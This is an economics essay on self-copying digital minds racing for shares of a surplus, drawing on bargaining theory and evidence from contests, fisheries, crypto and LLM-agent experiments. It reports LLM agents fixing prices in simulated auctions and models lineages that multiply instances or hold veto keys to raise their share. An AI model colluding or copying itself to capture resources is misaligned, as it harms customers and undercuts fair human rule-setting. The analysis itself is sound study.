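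One weakness of the argument is that it rests on a prediction of what human societies would do, and societies sometimes restrict reproduction unjustly. Humans voting on reactors would have a reason to keep the limits fair, because they would also be limiting themselves, but they would not have that reason when voting on limits for digital minds. The comparison is more convincing if digital minds help to write the rules, or if the rules apply to everyone who can reproduce quickly.

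It is also unclear how to treat illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal mass-produced copies, to reduce both the incentive to make them and the effects of doing so. An authority could also withhold their share of the surplus, but the copies would then suffer for their makers' offence. Fining the lineage avoids this. With a charge of 9 and 75 registered instances, a lineage gains about 9 units a year by making a hidden copy that collects a share. If the authority catches one in ten hidden copies, the fine has to be at least 90 units to deter this, and the authority has to be able to find a lineage to fine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI agents, warns that an unregistered copy could draw on public funds without any legal person being responsible for its acts.

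### Copies that do useful work

A high charge can also prevent worthwhile copying. In the opening case, the first copy takes 150 units from the other lineages. Suppose it also earns 3 units from useful work and needs 1 for upkeep. With a charge of 150, its lineage gains 2 units by making it, which is what the copy adds to the total. A second, equally useful copy would take only 100 units from the others, so the lineage would make it if charged 100 but not if charged a flat 150.

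So the charge should ideally equal what each copy takes from other lineages. If the authority passed that money on to the lineages that had lost it, every lineage would be back at its original 250 units, as if it had a fixed share. But the authority would need to know which lineage each copy belonged to. A flat charge is cruder, though it only requires the authority to know that a new instance exists.

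Another option is to exempt working copies that give up their claim to the surplus. They would take nothing from anyone, so there would be no reason to charge for them. But the minds that may most need an equal share would then go without one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may be too weak a safeguard, because an unusually compliant mind could make enough copies of itself to form an enormous exploited underclass.

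Hanson thought that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and their copies rather than forbid them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He admitted that governments might struggle to identify the losers, and that, counted per copy, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich. This is a fair criticism of where the money goes, but the copies may still be better off with the charge. At a charge of 9, each instance has 3.3 units left after paying for everything, compared with 0.33 when copying is free, because far fewer instances share the surplus.

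### Places that charge less

A lineage may be able to avoid a charge by copying itself somewhere else. Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploads would only delay them until some country allowed them. Similarly, if one country charges 9 units per copy, another charges 2, and copies from both have equal claims on the surplus, lineages will copy where the charge is lower and run 250 instances instead of 75.

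Governments would also have a reason to undercut each other. If two countries both charge 9 and split the copies evenly, each collects about 338 units. If one lowers its charge to 8.9, it attracts all the copies and collects about 674. The other can then go lower still, and this can continue until the charge barely covers the cost of registering a copy.

Some governments may want to attract AI entities for other reasons. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. This suggests that countries may not all want the same limits, though promoting that idea is very different from offering digital minds cheap copies.

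The body that divides the surplus could avoid this competition by collecting the charge when an instance claims its share, wherever the copying took place. This works for a single common fund, but not when copies move to a country to claim that country's basic income or vote in its elections. That country could require newcomers to pay on arrival or wait before they qualify, as some countries do with human migrants.

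Governments could also agree on a common limit. De la Croix and Gosseries consider giving birth quotas to countries, which could trade them and choose their own policies at home. A treaty on copies could work the same way, if governments trusted one another to keep it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals might jointly build "treaty bots", AI systems designed to enforce an agreement permanently, though one side might hide a flaw in the bots that the other could not detect. They are less confident that AI would help governments reach an agreement.

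### Who sets the limit

If every instance has a vote, the minds that a cap is meant to limit can vote to raise it. A lineage that already has a majority might prefer to freeze numbers to protect its lead. A cap would therefore be safest if it were in place before copying became cheap, or if votes on it did not depend on the number of instances.

Giving the decision to humans or to the founding lineages creates the opposite problem. They gain from every claimant they keep out, and they can always say that they are preventing waste. Tying the cap to living standards would leave them less room to exclude newcomers. For example, if each instance had to receive at least 10 units of the surplus, the cap would be 100 instances now and 200 if the surplus doubled. People would still argue about whether 10 units was the right standard, but newcomers would get places automatically as the surplus grew.

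## Does adding parties raise a lineage's share?

Charges and caps on copies are useful only if a lineage gets a larger share by having more instances. A law that pays every mind the same amount guarantees this, but a bargain between humans and digital minds might not. People who expect a wasteful race to make copies and people who doubt it first disagree about this.

### The Nash bargaining solution

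Most work on this question starts from a formula in John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, state the formula for any number of parties. If party i receives x_i, and its disagreement point (what it gets if the talks fail) is d_i, the Nash solution is the possible division that maximises

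(x_1 − d_1) × (x_2 − d_2) × … × (x_n − d_n)

Suppose utility is linear, so that each extra unit is worth as much to a party as the one before. The parties' gains then add up to a fixed total, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each party gets its disagreement point plus an equal part of the gains:

x_i = d_i + (S − D)/n

Here D is the sum of all the disagreement points and n is the number of parties.

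Nash derived his bargaining solution from a few conditions, one of which is that parties in identical positions receive the same amount. A copy that joins the bargaining is in the same position as every other party, so it gets the same amount a stranger would. A lineage's share therefore depends on how many copies it has in the bargaining.

If a human bargains with k instances of a lineage and neither side has anything to fall back on, the lineage gets k/(k + 1) of the surplus. One instance gets half, two get two-thirds between them, and nine get 90 percent. The contest model assumes this same division per head.

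Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped the condition about identical positions, which allows solutions in which one party has more bargaining weight than another. He showed that these unequal solutions are exactly the ones that arise when players in the equal solution are replicated. A lineage with nine seats bargaining against one human therefore does as well as a single mind with nine times the human's weight.

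Real copies may not bargain this well. In Rasmusen's model of two people splitting a pie, the one with the bigger share loses more if talks fail and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes them towards an equal split. If nine copies share one goal and together expect 90 percent, each stands to lose the full 90 percent. By Rasmusen's reasoning, they should be softer negotiators than nine strangers who expect 10 percent each. The Nash formula gives the same total in both cases, but Rasmusen's reasoning supports that result only when each copy bargains for its own share.

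### Splitting when the parties have something to fall back on

Suppose a human and a lineage divide 100 units. If they fail to agree, the human gets 40 and the lineage gets 20, so agreement gains them 40 units in total. If the lineage bargains as one party, each side gets half of those gains, leaving the lineage with 40 units and the human with 60. If the lineage splits into two instances that each have a fallback of 10, the three parties share the gains equally. The two instances then get 23.3 each, or 46.7 together, and the human gets 53.3.

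As the lineage adds instances, its total approaches 60, but the human never falls below 40, because splitting captures more of the gains from agreement without reducing the human's fallback. A human who could live well without any agreement therefore has little to fear from copies joining the negotiation, while one with no fallback could lose almost everything.

Good fallbacks also limit the waste. If four lineages divide 1,000 units and each has a fallback of 200, they compete only for the remaining 200 units. If copying uses 1 unit per instance and every instance gets a seat, they would run 150 instances in total instead of 750.

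These figures assume that the lineage can divide its fallback. But its 20 units might come from a machine that all its instances have to operate together, so an instance that left alone would get nothing. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, propose a solution for such cases. They still maximise the product of gains over individual disagreement points, but what a group could get by itself only sets a minimum for the group's total. With two instances, the parties then divide 60 units of gains three ways, and the lineage gets 40, the same as before it split.

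| Instances in the lineage | Lineage's total if instances divide the fallback | Lineage's total if only all instances together can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 45 |
| 10 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

In the last column, the lineage gains nothing from the first copy because the original gives up its own fallback, but it still gains from later copies.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

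Three equal players with no fallbacks each get a third of the surplus. If two of them merge and negotiate as one, the Nash solution gives the pair a half, down from the two-thirds they had between them. The economist John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and it became known as the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually expect merging to make a party stronger. Copying is the reverse case, in which a party negotiating with one other splits in two and raises its share from a half to two-thirds.

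Chae and Heidhues's *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* gives a solution for bargaining between groups, treating each group as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under this solution, merging is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where there is no surplus unless everybody agrees. Bergantiños and colleagues' version of the formula raises each party's gain to the power 1/(size of its group) before multiplying the gains together. Two merged players then each have half the weight of a lone player, and every group gets the same total. Bergantiños and colleagues also proved that five other ways of dividing a surplus among grouped players agree with this solution in pure bargaining, so the result does not depend much on the method used.

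One condition of the solution is that a group of identical members can send a single representative without changing what any member receives. Few human groups are that uniform, but a lineage of fresh copies is. If everyone treats the lineage as one group, it gets the same total with a thousand instances as with one. The theory that shows a gain from splitting therefore also includes a division that removes it, much as proportional division does for claims. The other parties will prefer to count the lineage as one party, even though it will want to be counted as many.

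Chae and Heidhues found that merging can benefit parties when bargaining is not pure, meaning that some parties can do without others. Their separate paper, *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, showed that two players on the same side of two independent markets can gain bargaining power by combining, as when cable operators in different areas negotiate jointly with broadcasters. A lineage whose instances deal with different customers might therefore do better as one party than as several.

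### Rights to talk

Chae and Heidhues attributed the paradox to the number of "rights to talk". When players merge, they exchange several of these rights for one, which improves the position of everyone outside the group. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal.

A simple game shows why that right is worth so much. In each round, chance picks one party to propose a division, and every other party has to accept it. After a rejection the surplus shrinks to a fraction δ of its size and a new round begins. A party will accept δ times what it expects to get in a fresh round, so the proposer offers the others exactly that and keeps the rest. Let p be a party's chance of being the proposer and v its expected fraction of the surplus. Then

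v = p × (1 − δ(1 − v)) + (1 − p) × δv

which simplifies to v = p. Each party expects a share equal to its chance of making the proposal. A lineage with two of three equal chances gets two-thirds, but if its two instances have to take turns using a single chance in two, they get a half. In this game a party that can refuse but never propose gets nothing, because the others only have to offer it what it would get by waiting, which is zero.

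Vidal-Puga's own game has two stages. First, a randomly chosen member of each group makes a proposal, which the group's other members must accept for it to advance. Then one group's proposal is picked at random, and the other groups accept or reject it. After a rejection, there is some chance that the proposer has to leave the game, or its whole group if the rejection came in the second stage. In an earlier version, every group's proposal had the same chance of being picked. In the later version, the chance is proportional to the group's size, so members keep their right to talk when they join a group.

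He applied both versions to a case in which two of three players bargain as a unit. When groups have equal chances, joining lowers each partner's expected payoff from 1.135 to 1.125. When chances depend on group size, joining raises it to 1.167, so the paradox disappears.

Vidal-Puga ends with an example very close to copying. Two players must agree to divide 1 unit, so each expects a half. A third player, who contributes nothing to any agreement, then joins the second. If the newcomer has a right to talk, the first player's expected payoff falls to a third, the second gets seven-twelfths and the newcomer gets one-twelfth. Together, the second player and the newcomer expect two-thirds, up from the half that the second player expected alone.

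A familiar tactic, which Vidal-Puga takes from the game theorists Hart and Kurz, makes this seem less odd. A negotiator who has to check with a husband or wife before agreeing may get a better deal, even if the spouse brings no money, because the other side has to convince both of them.

### Models in which numbers make no difference

Other models appear to contradict this. In *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai and Watanabe (2005) studied a game with randomly chosen proposers in which players could first form coalitions and agree how to redistribute their winnings. The players all join one coalition, and each gets what it would have got bargaining alone. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, explains that the result depends on letting members of a coalition continue to act individually. Players who merge therefore keep their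 separate rights to talk.

But this game has a fixed number of players, so it shows only that two existing players neither gain nor lose by forming a coalition, not that a player gains nothing by adding another. If a human faces one instance in the same game, the lineage's expected share is a half. With a second instance as a full player, it is two-thirds, whether or not the two instances form a coalition.

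The neutral result also requires linear utility. In Imai's example, one player values money linearly and two value it by its square root. The Nash solution gives the first player half the money and the others a quarter each. If the two send a single representative, their joint share drops from a half to a third. They can raise it to two-thirds with a binding contract that promises one of them an amount rising with the square of what the pair wins. The square cancels the square root, so that member bargains as hard as someone with linear utility, though they may not end up better off. A lone mind has nobody to sign such a contract with, so it could have a reason to make one copy even if extra seats brought nothing.

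*Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups dividing a fixed surplus through a treaty that a set majority of each group's members must ratify. A group's total share does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority required for ratification. The Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains the effect of the majority rule with a treaty between Canada and the United States. If a simple majority of senators could ratify it, Canada would only need a deal that was good for 26 of the 50 states, and could play the rest off against them. A two-thirds rule would force Canada to satisfy 34.

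Suppose a lineage of 100 instances ratifies by simple majority. The human must win over 51 of them. If the lineage doubles, the human must win over 101 of 200, which is almost the same fraction. The lineage would gain more by switching to a two-thirds rule, which requires no hardware. It should also be wary of leaving the talks to a few delegates. Sethi and Yoo found that delegation lowers the group's total, since members who cannot shape the proposal will settle for less. In another version of the model, they found that the smaller group extracts more, so copying would hurt the lineage.

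These models differ in how they treat a new member. In Nash's formula, and in games where everyone has an equal chance to propose, the new member bargains as a separate party. In the treaty model, it joins one of two existing sides and gets a vote within that side, so the human still faces one opponent.

### What a copy that adds nothing can earn

The Shapley value divides a surplus by what each party contributes. The parties arrive one at a time, and each receives what it adds to the amount those already present can produce. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of arrival. A party that never adds anything gets nothing, so this looks like a good defence against idle copies.

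The effect of copying on a lineage's share depends on whether the copy's consent is necessary. Suppose a human and a digital mind together produce 100 units and neither can produce anything alone. The Shapley value averages what each party adds over every order in which they could arrive. Each gets 50, because each arrives second in half of the orders. The table shows what happens when the digital mind makes one copy. The last column uses Guillermo Owen's 1977 variant, which averages only over orders in which members of a group arrive consecutively.

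| Role of the copy | Human | Original | Copy | Lineage's total | Total if the lineage counts as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 50 | 50 | – | 50 | 50 |
| The copy adds nothing and the original is still necessary | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Either the original or the copy is enough | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Nothing happens unless all three agree | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50 |

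In the third case, copying reduces the lineage's income by a third, because the human needs only one of the two instances and can play them off against each other. With nine interchangeable instances, the lineage would get only a tenth of the surplus. A software mind that copies itself to do the same job may easily end up in this position, and it would then want its instances to bargain as a single union.

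In the last case, the copy does no more work than before, but it has a veto because production stops without its consent, and it gets as much as the human does. Every party in the Nash solution also has a veto, since one refusal leaves everyone with their disagreement points. The two approaches disagree only about a copy without a veto.

A copy that increases output earns a share even if it has no veto. Suppose the human and the original can still produce 100 units without the copy, but 130 with it. The three share the extra 30 equally, so the human and the original get 60 each and the copy gets 10. The copying makes the human better off, which never happens when a copy only adds a claimant to a fixed surplus.

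### Dividing one preference into several

A party might also enlarge its share without adding bargaining weight, by splitting what it wants into separate parts. An online post about conflicts within a single mind describes an agent that gives a weight of two-thirds to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. It does not know which of five equally likely worlds it is in. An hour of work does twice as much good in the second world as in the first, three times as much in the third, and so on.

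If one gaming component cares about average playing time over all five worlds, the weighted Nash solution has the agent play all the time in the first two worlds and work all the time in the other three, so it plays 40 percent of the time on average. Now suppose five gaming components replace that one, each with a fifth of its weight and each caring only about play in its own world. The agent then plays all the time in the first world, half the time in the second, a third in the third, and so on down to a fifth in the last. Average playing time rises to about 46 percent, and the good done by the agent's work falls by a sixth.

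The total weight on gaming has not changed, but the components gain because none of them will give up its own play for more play somewhere else, so the other side has to satisfy all of them. Copies that want different things could gain in the same way, even under a rule that made them share one party's weight. But the effect is small compared with adding parties that each have full weight. If each of the five components had kept the original's full weight, play would have taken up about 78 percent of the agent's time.

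### When copies stop sharing the original's goals

A larger total for the lineage may not benefit the mind that made the copies. With fallbacks of 40 and 20, splitting raised the lineage's total from 40 units to 46.7, but the original's portion fell from 40 to 23.3. A copy with its own seat may come to want the other 23.3 units for itself.

The original could try to prevent this with a contract requiring the copy to hand over its winnings. But if the contract also dictated the copy's vote, the human could fairly object that the two were a single party. The original wants a copy independent enough to count as a separate party and loyal enough to hand over its winnings, but a more independent copy is likely to be less loyal.

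Divergence also weakens a lineage when its rivals can choose which members to deal with. If a majority can ratify a deal, the human can offer 51 instances good terms and the other 49 nothing. Instances that cared only about the lineage's total would reject this, but self-interested ones might not. Disagreement can also help a group. Humphreys, who modelled ratification of international agreements, found that negotiators benefit from dissension within their own group on issues that divide them from the other side, and from having similar members on issues where the two sides' negotiators agree. The two sides disagree about the size of their shares, so a few copies that hold out for more might help their lineage, provided the deal needs their consent.

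Members with separate interests may also stop paying for the lineage's growth. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to provide things that benefit all their members, because each member bears the full expense of its own contribution and receives only a small part of the benefit. Shmuel Nitzan's *Collective Rent Dissipation* (1991) applied this reasoning to rent-seeking groups that compete for a prize and divide it among their members, where the amount they spend depends on how they divide it.

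Suppose four lineages, each with ten members, compete for 1,000 units, and a lineage's share is proportional to the number of seats its members buy at 1 unit per seat.

| How members treat what the lineage wins | Units spent on seats | Units left per member |
|---|---|---|
| All members share one goal | 750 | 6.25 |
| Each wants units for itself, and the lineage divides its winnings equally | 75 | 23.1 |
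| Each wants units for itself, and the lineage divides its winnings by what each member spent | 975 | 0.6 |

When a lineage divides its income equally among its members, a member that buys a seat gets only a tenth of what the seat brings in. Spending therefore falls to a tenth of what it would be if each lineage acted as one, and this failure to cooperate leaves everyone better off. But if members who spend more also receive more, all forty compete with their own relatives as well as with other lineages, and almost nothing is left after spending.

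So divergence does not reliably end the race. It slows the race if lineages divide their winnings equally. But a lineage that rewards members for buying seats will take most of the surplus from lineages that don't, which gives those lineages a reason to start rewarding their members too.

### How a copy gets a seat

A lineage cannot make its copies parties just by declaring them so. The human can refuse to negotiate with more than one of them, and the copies can refuse to agree to anything unless they all take part. The bargaining formulas take the list of parties as given, so they cannot settle this dispute. Vidal-Puga quotes the economist Ken Binmore's view that bargaining power comes from the strategic advantages people get from their circumstances. On that view, a copy has bargaining power only if its circumstances give it such an advantage.

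A law could provide a veto, for instance by requiring the consent of every mind that a deal affects. Physical control could also provide one. If a power station needs two keys and the original gives one to its copy, the human needs two consents instead of one. Someone who cannot copy can still add vetoes by giving a key to a friend, or by promising to sign nothing without a committee's approval. Holding a key also takes far fewer resources than running a mind, so a race for vetoes might need little upkeep.

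Adding parties could waste much of a deal's value through delay. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), in *Collective Hold-Up*, modelled a single buyer, such as a lobbyist or an entrepreneur, who has to win over the members of a group one at a time. When the buyer is willing to pay a lot, strengthening the group's bargaining position delays agreement and leaves its members worse off. A lineage that added many parties with vetoes could hurt itself in the same way.

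A new instance raises its lineage's share of a bargain if the other parties need its separate consent and it can make its own proposals. If it only joins an existing party, the lineage has one more member to support from the same share. Most lineages would find it easier to create another instance than to get the others to recognise it as a separate party.

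## Do competitors really spend the prize away?

If extra instances bring a lineage a larger share, the contest model predicts that m equal lineages will together spend (m − 1)/m of the surplus on running them. Sceptics doubt that real competitors would waste so much when they could keep it by all holding back. Nobody has yet seen digital minds copy themselves to gain a larger share, so the evidence comes from other competitors: students in laboratories, fishing fleets, holders of cryptocurrency accounts, parents and, most recently, AI agents.

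### Laboratory contests

In a standard contest experiment, each person receives some money and decides how much of it to spend competing for a prize. Nobody gets back what they spend. A person's chance of winning equals their share of the group's total spending, so the model predicts that each of m people will spend (m − 1)/m² of the prize. Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989. People competed in pairs for $8, and on average each spent significantly more than the predicted $2.

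Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments of this kind. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the model predicts, and the median excess was 72 percent. In a four-person contest, that excess would raise the waste from 75 to 129 percent of the prize. Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in contests*, still calls overspending widespread.

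The excess grows with the number of contestants. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) put people in groups of two, four or nine for ten rounds, with new groups each round. Each person could spend up to 1,200 tokens per round to compete for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10.

| Contestants | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Predicted waste | Actual waste |
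|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 75% | 120% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 89% | 293% |

People should spend less as the group grows, but they spent about the same in every group, so groups of nine together spent over $29 on average for a $10 prize. Average spending in these groups fell only a little with experience, from about 345 tokens in the first round to 307 in the last, although anyone who knew how the others were behaving would have done best to spend nothing. When people changed their spending, 65 percent of the changes in pairs were in the direction that would have earned more in the previous round, compared with 49 percent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance.

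Mistakes probably explain part of this. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the model predicted that each would spend 22.5. Those who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend up to 40 spent 21. Confused people who choose almost at random will spend more when their limit is higher. Their mistakes also cost them little. If one of four contestants spends twice the predicted amount and the others keep to it, that contestant still makes 40 percent of the predicted profit.

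Some people also value winning for its own sake. In another experiment, more than 40 percent of participants spent money on a contest whose prize was worth nothing, and those who did also tended to spend more when the prize was real. Others seem to care about coming out ahead of their rivals, even at some expense to themselves.

A digital lineage that calculated well would avoid the mistakes, but it would still spend the predicted amount, which is most of the surplus. A desire to beat rivals could be more persistent. Sheremeta mentions evolutionary models in which the contestants who outdo their rivals survive, whether or not they earn the most. The eager copiers described earlier, who kept copying after calculating lineages had stopped, prevail in the same way.

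Competitors are unlikely to keep wasting more than 100 percent of the prize outside the laboratory. The participants were spending the experimenter's money, and they spent less when they had earned it or received it in small instalments. A lineage that spent three times its share every year would need another source of income.

Most of these experiments also award the whole prize to one winner, whereas a division per head gives everyone a share. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, compared single-winner prizes with shared ones. Groups of four competed for a prize of 80 over 30 rounds, and the researchers also varied how the cost of effort rose. The version closest to copying divides the prize in proportion to effort and charges the same for every unit. People still lost money on average in that version, so the average group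 must have spent more than the whole prize, while the prediction was 75 percent of it. Sharing the prize did not significantly reduce overspending unless each additional unit of effort also cost more than the one before. But Chowdhury and colleagues note that two older experiments with shared prizes had found little or no overspending.

Talking affected spending much more than the form of the prize did. When two contestants, or two competing groups, could communicate, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, people avoided a contest by paying the other side not to compete or by tossing a coin for the prize, even when the agreement was not binding. Facing the same opponents repeatedly had no reliable effect across the 30 studies. Participants knew exactly how many rivals they had, and no newcomer could join partway through to exploit a low-spending agreement.

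### Fisheries

Fisheries provide evidence from whole industries over decades. H. Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, tried to explain why fishermen on rich grounds so often earned little. Nobody owns the fish until somebody catches them. People deciding whether to buy a boat compare its cost with the average catch per boat and ignore the fish they will be taking from everyone else. So boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat.

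Suppose N boats together catch fish worth N × (100 − N) units a year, and each boat costs 20 units a year to run. With 40 boats, the catch is worth 2,400 units, the boats cost 800 and the fleet makes a profit of 1,600. But each boat brings in 60 units, three times its cost, so more people buy boats. They stop at 80 boats, when the catch is worth 1,600 units and the boats cost 1,600. The profit is gone, and the larger fleet catches less than the smaller one because it has depleted the stock.

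Gordon's boat owners behave like the eager copiers. An owner with only one boat doesn't bear the loss when it reduces the catch of other boats, so new boats keep joining until the profit reaches zero.

Actual losses seem close to this prediction. In *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017), the World Bank estimated that the world's marine fisheries made a net gain of about $3 billion in 2012. With roughly two-fifths less fishing, they could have made about $86 billion a year once fish stocks had recovered, so they lost about 97 percent of the possible gain. The estimate is rough because it treats all the world's fisheries as a single fishery. It also includes the loss from depleted stocks, whereas a surplus of electricity or computing power would not shrink just because more minds claimed part of it.

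Alaska's halibut fishery had a limit on the total catch, but each crew still raced to catch as much as it could before the fleet reached that limit. By the early 1990s the season had shrunk to a few 24-hour openings. In 1995 the government gave each eligible owner a fixed fraction of the catch, which the owner could use at any time or sell, and the season lengthened to about eight months. These quotas resembled giving each lineage a set share of a fixed surplus that would otherwise go to whoever makes the most claims.

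*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) covers more than 11,000 fisheries. By 2003, about 14 percent of the fisheries with individual shares had collapsed, compared with 28 percent of the others. Fisheries that adopt such shares may be better run to begin with, so the shares may not account for the whole difference.

Fishing fleets are good evidence that large numbers of uncoordinated competitors can lose nearly all of a valuable resource, even though most of them can see it happening. But they provide little evidence about timing, because a fleet takes years to build, while a lineage with access to spare hardware could reach the same point much sooner.

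### Cryptocurrency accounts and mining

Creating another account on a cryptocurrency network costs almost nothing, so it resembles copying more than buying a boat does. Projects sometimes give newly issued tokens to people who have used their service. In September 2020 the exchange Uniswap gave 400 tokens, worth more than $1,000 at the time, to every account that had traded on it before the start of that month. Uniswap had not announced the rule in advance, so nobody could open extra accounts in response. But people then began to expect similar gifts from other projects.

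Hop, a service for moving tokens between networks, announced its own distribution in 2022. It excluded about 10,000 of the roughly 43,000 qualifying accounts, judging that people had created them to be counted more than once. Two years later another project, LayerZero, estimated that its network had about 800,000 such accounts.

These figures show that people do pose as many users when each account brings a payment and costs very little. They are less useful for measuring waste. A project counts only the false accounts it detects and may wrongly exclude some honest users, and we can't work out what anyone spent from the number of accounts. Most of the harm is probably a transfer from people with one account to people with hundreds.

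Bitcoin mining, where rewards depend on computing power and not on the number of accounts, gives a better idea of how much competitors spend. In a 2025 survey of the industry, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that miners used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and typically paid about $45 per megawatt-hour. That comes to about $6 billion. At mid-2024 prices, the new bitcoins they received in a year were worth about $11 billion. Miners therefore spent more than half of the reward on electricity, before paying for machines, buildings and staff.

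The contest model predicts that thousands of competing miners will spend almost all of the reward on costs. But miners with unusually cheap electricity keep a profit, and some of the money spent on machines is profit for the chip makers, so the resources used up are worth less than the total spending. Prat and Walter (2021) tested the reasoning more directly in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*. Assuming that miners buy machines whenever the expected reward covers the cost, they accurately predicted the network's computing power from the price of bitcoin.

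Mining is the closest real parallel to a lineage that copies itself for a larger share of a fixed reward, since miners can add identical machines and earn in proportion to how many they run. The main difference is that the machines are only equipment, so a miner can switch them off when the price falls. Switching off surplus minds may be wrong, so a population of copies may not shrink as easily as it grew.

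### Payments for children

Human families sometimes receive more when they have more members. Before England reformed its poor law in 1834, many parishes paid labourers an allowance for each child after the second, third or fourth. Malthus thought these payments encouraged the poor to have children they could not support.

George Boyer (1989) tested this claim in *Malthus Was Right after All*, using records from parishes in southeastern England and allowing for differences in wages, housing, infant mortality and other factors. Birth rates were about a quarter higher in parishes that paid allowances from the third child onwards than in parishes that paid none, and the difference was smaller where payments started with a later child. In *The Demographic Impact of the Old Poor Law* (1980), James Huzel had compared parishes with and without allowances and found no sign that the allowances raised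 birth rates. Boyer thought such comparisons missed the effect because they did not account for other differences between parishes. But his result depends on having measured the right differences, which is hard to check two centuries later.

Alaska is a closer match to a division per head. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal dividend from the earnings of its oil fund. The total does not depend on the number of residents, so each new baby slightly reduces everyone else's payment. Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2020), in *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and found that the dividend increased births during the 1980s. Alaska is only one state, though, and its oil economy boomed and slumped in the same decade.

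Neither case is a good guide to copying. For most of the 1980s the dividend was less than $1,000 a year, far below the cost of raising a child, so the contest model predicts that nobody would have a child for the money. Any extra births probably came from parents who already wanted a child and could now afford one sooner. Parents also have to wait nine months, can have only a limited number of children, and usually value them for reasons unrelated to public funds. Finding no effect on births would therefore be weak evidence that payments per head wouldn't encourage copying. A positive effect shows that such payments can influence reproduction even when it is slow and expensive, but we can't infer from it how many copies a lineage would make if each one brought in ten times its upkeep.

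### AI agents that compete for shares

Experiments with AI agents come closer to the case of digital minds, though as far as anyone knows, none of the agents has any welfare at stake. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Google's language model Gemini Pro bid for part of a shared resource. Each agent paid its bid, as a lineage pays for its copies, and received a fraction of the resource equal to its share of the total bids.

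Agents told to consider only the current round settled on the bids the contest model predicts. With two agents and a resource worth 2 units, that means 0.5 units each, so together they spend half the resource's value. In a separate quantity-setting game, agents told to maximise their total over many rounds mostly made small, cautious changes, and where they ended up depended on their first moves.

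A third set of instructions explained that if all the agents reduced their bids by the same factor, each would get the same share as before while bidding less. It told them to try a low bid, match a partner who also bid low, and punish one who took advantage. One agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, a total of 15 percent of the resource's value. The lower bidder received a smaller share but made a larger profit than before. It kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the other to follow, and over repeated trials the pair came close to the best joint outcome.

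This is evidence that such agents can hold back, but not that they would think of doing so themselves, since the instructions set out the whole strategy. With more than two agents, the restraint worked if they could see one another's bids but failed if they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues also found, from the agents' written reasoning, that the agents gave less weight to the others' profits as the last round approached, and almost none after another agent raised its bid.

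Lineages would find the same strategy harder to use. An agent can punish a rival with a high bid and lower it in the next round, but a lineage that makes a thousand copies for the same purpose must then support those minds or switch them off.

AI agents have also colluded in simulated markets. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports how often various models tried to fix prices in a simulated auction where they could exchange messages. Another model read the records and scored how illegal the behaviour looked. Serious price fixing appeared in 75 percent of games with Grok 4, 36 percent with Claude Opus 4 and 19 percent with an early version of Grok 3. These are 2025 models, and an auction is not a contest for shares, but the results fit the laboratory evidence that competitors who can talk may agree not to compete. Although such an agreement would hurt customers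 in a market, it would save resources in a copying contest.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports on tournaments held in late 2025, in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and tried to win more states than its opponent. Humans took all of the top ten places, even when language models submitted as many entries as people did. Every entrant had the same budget, so the tournaments don't measure waste, but they are a reason not to assume that every AI agent will calculate as agents do in the theoretical model.

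### Simulated populations that can expand

The agents in these experiments could not reproduce, but Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, built a simulation in which agents can use resources to expand. Language-model agents run 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and must trade with each other to make beer. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In each round, 40 farms close, and each remaining farm's chance of winning a vacancy is proportional to its investment. A new farm inherits the written principles of the farm that won the vacancy. All the agents also revise their principles after each round, and random changes occur.

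Chassang studied whether concern for humans would survive in such a population, so he did not measure rent dissipation. But there are always 100 farms, so investment affects only who gets the vacant ones. In that respect, investment is like spending on copies to win parts of a fixed surplus.
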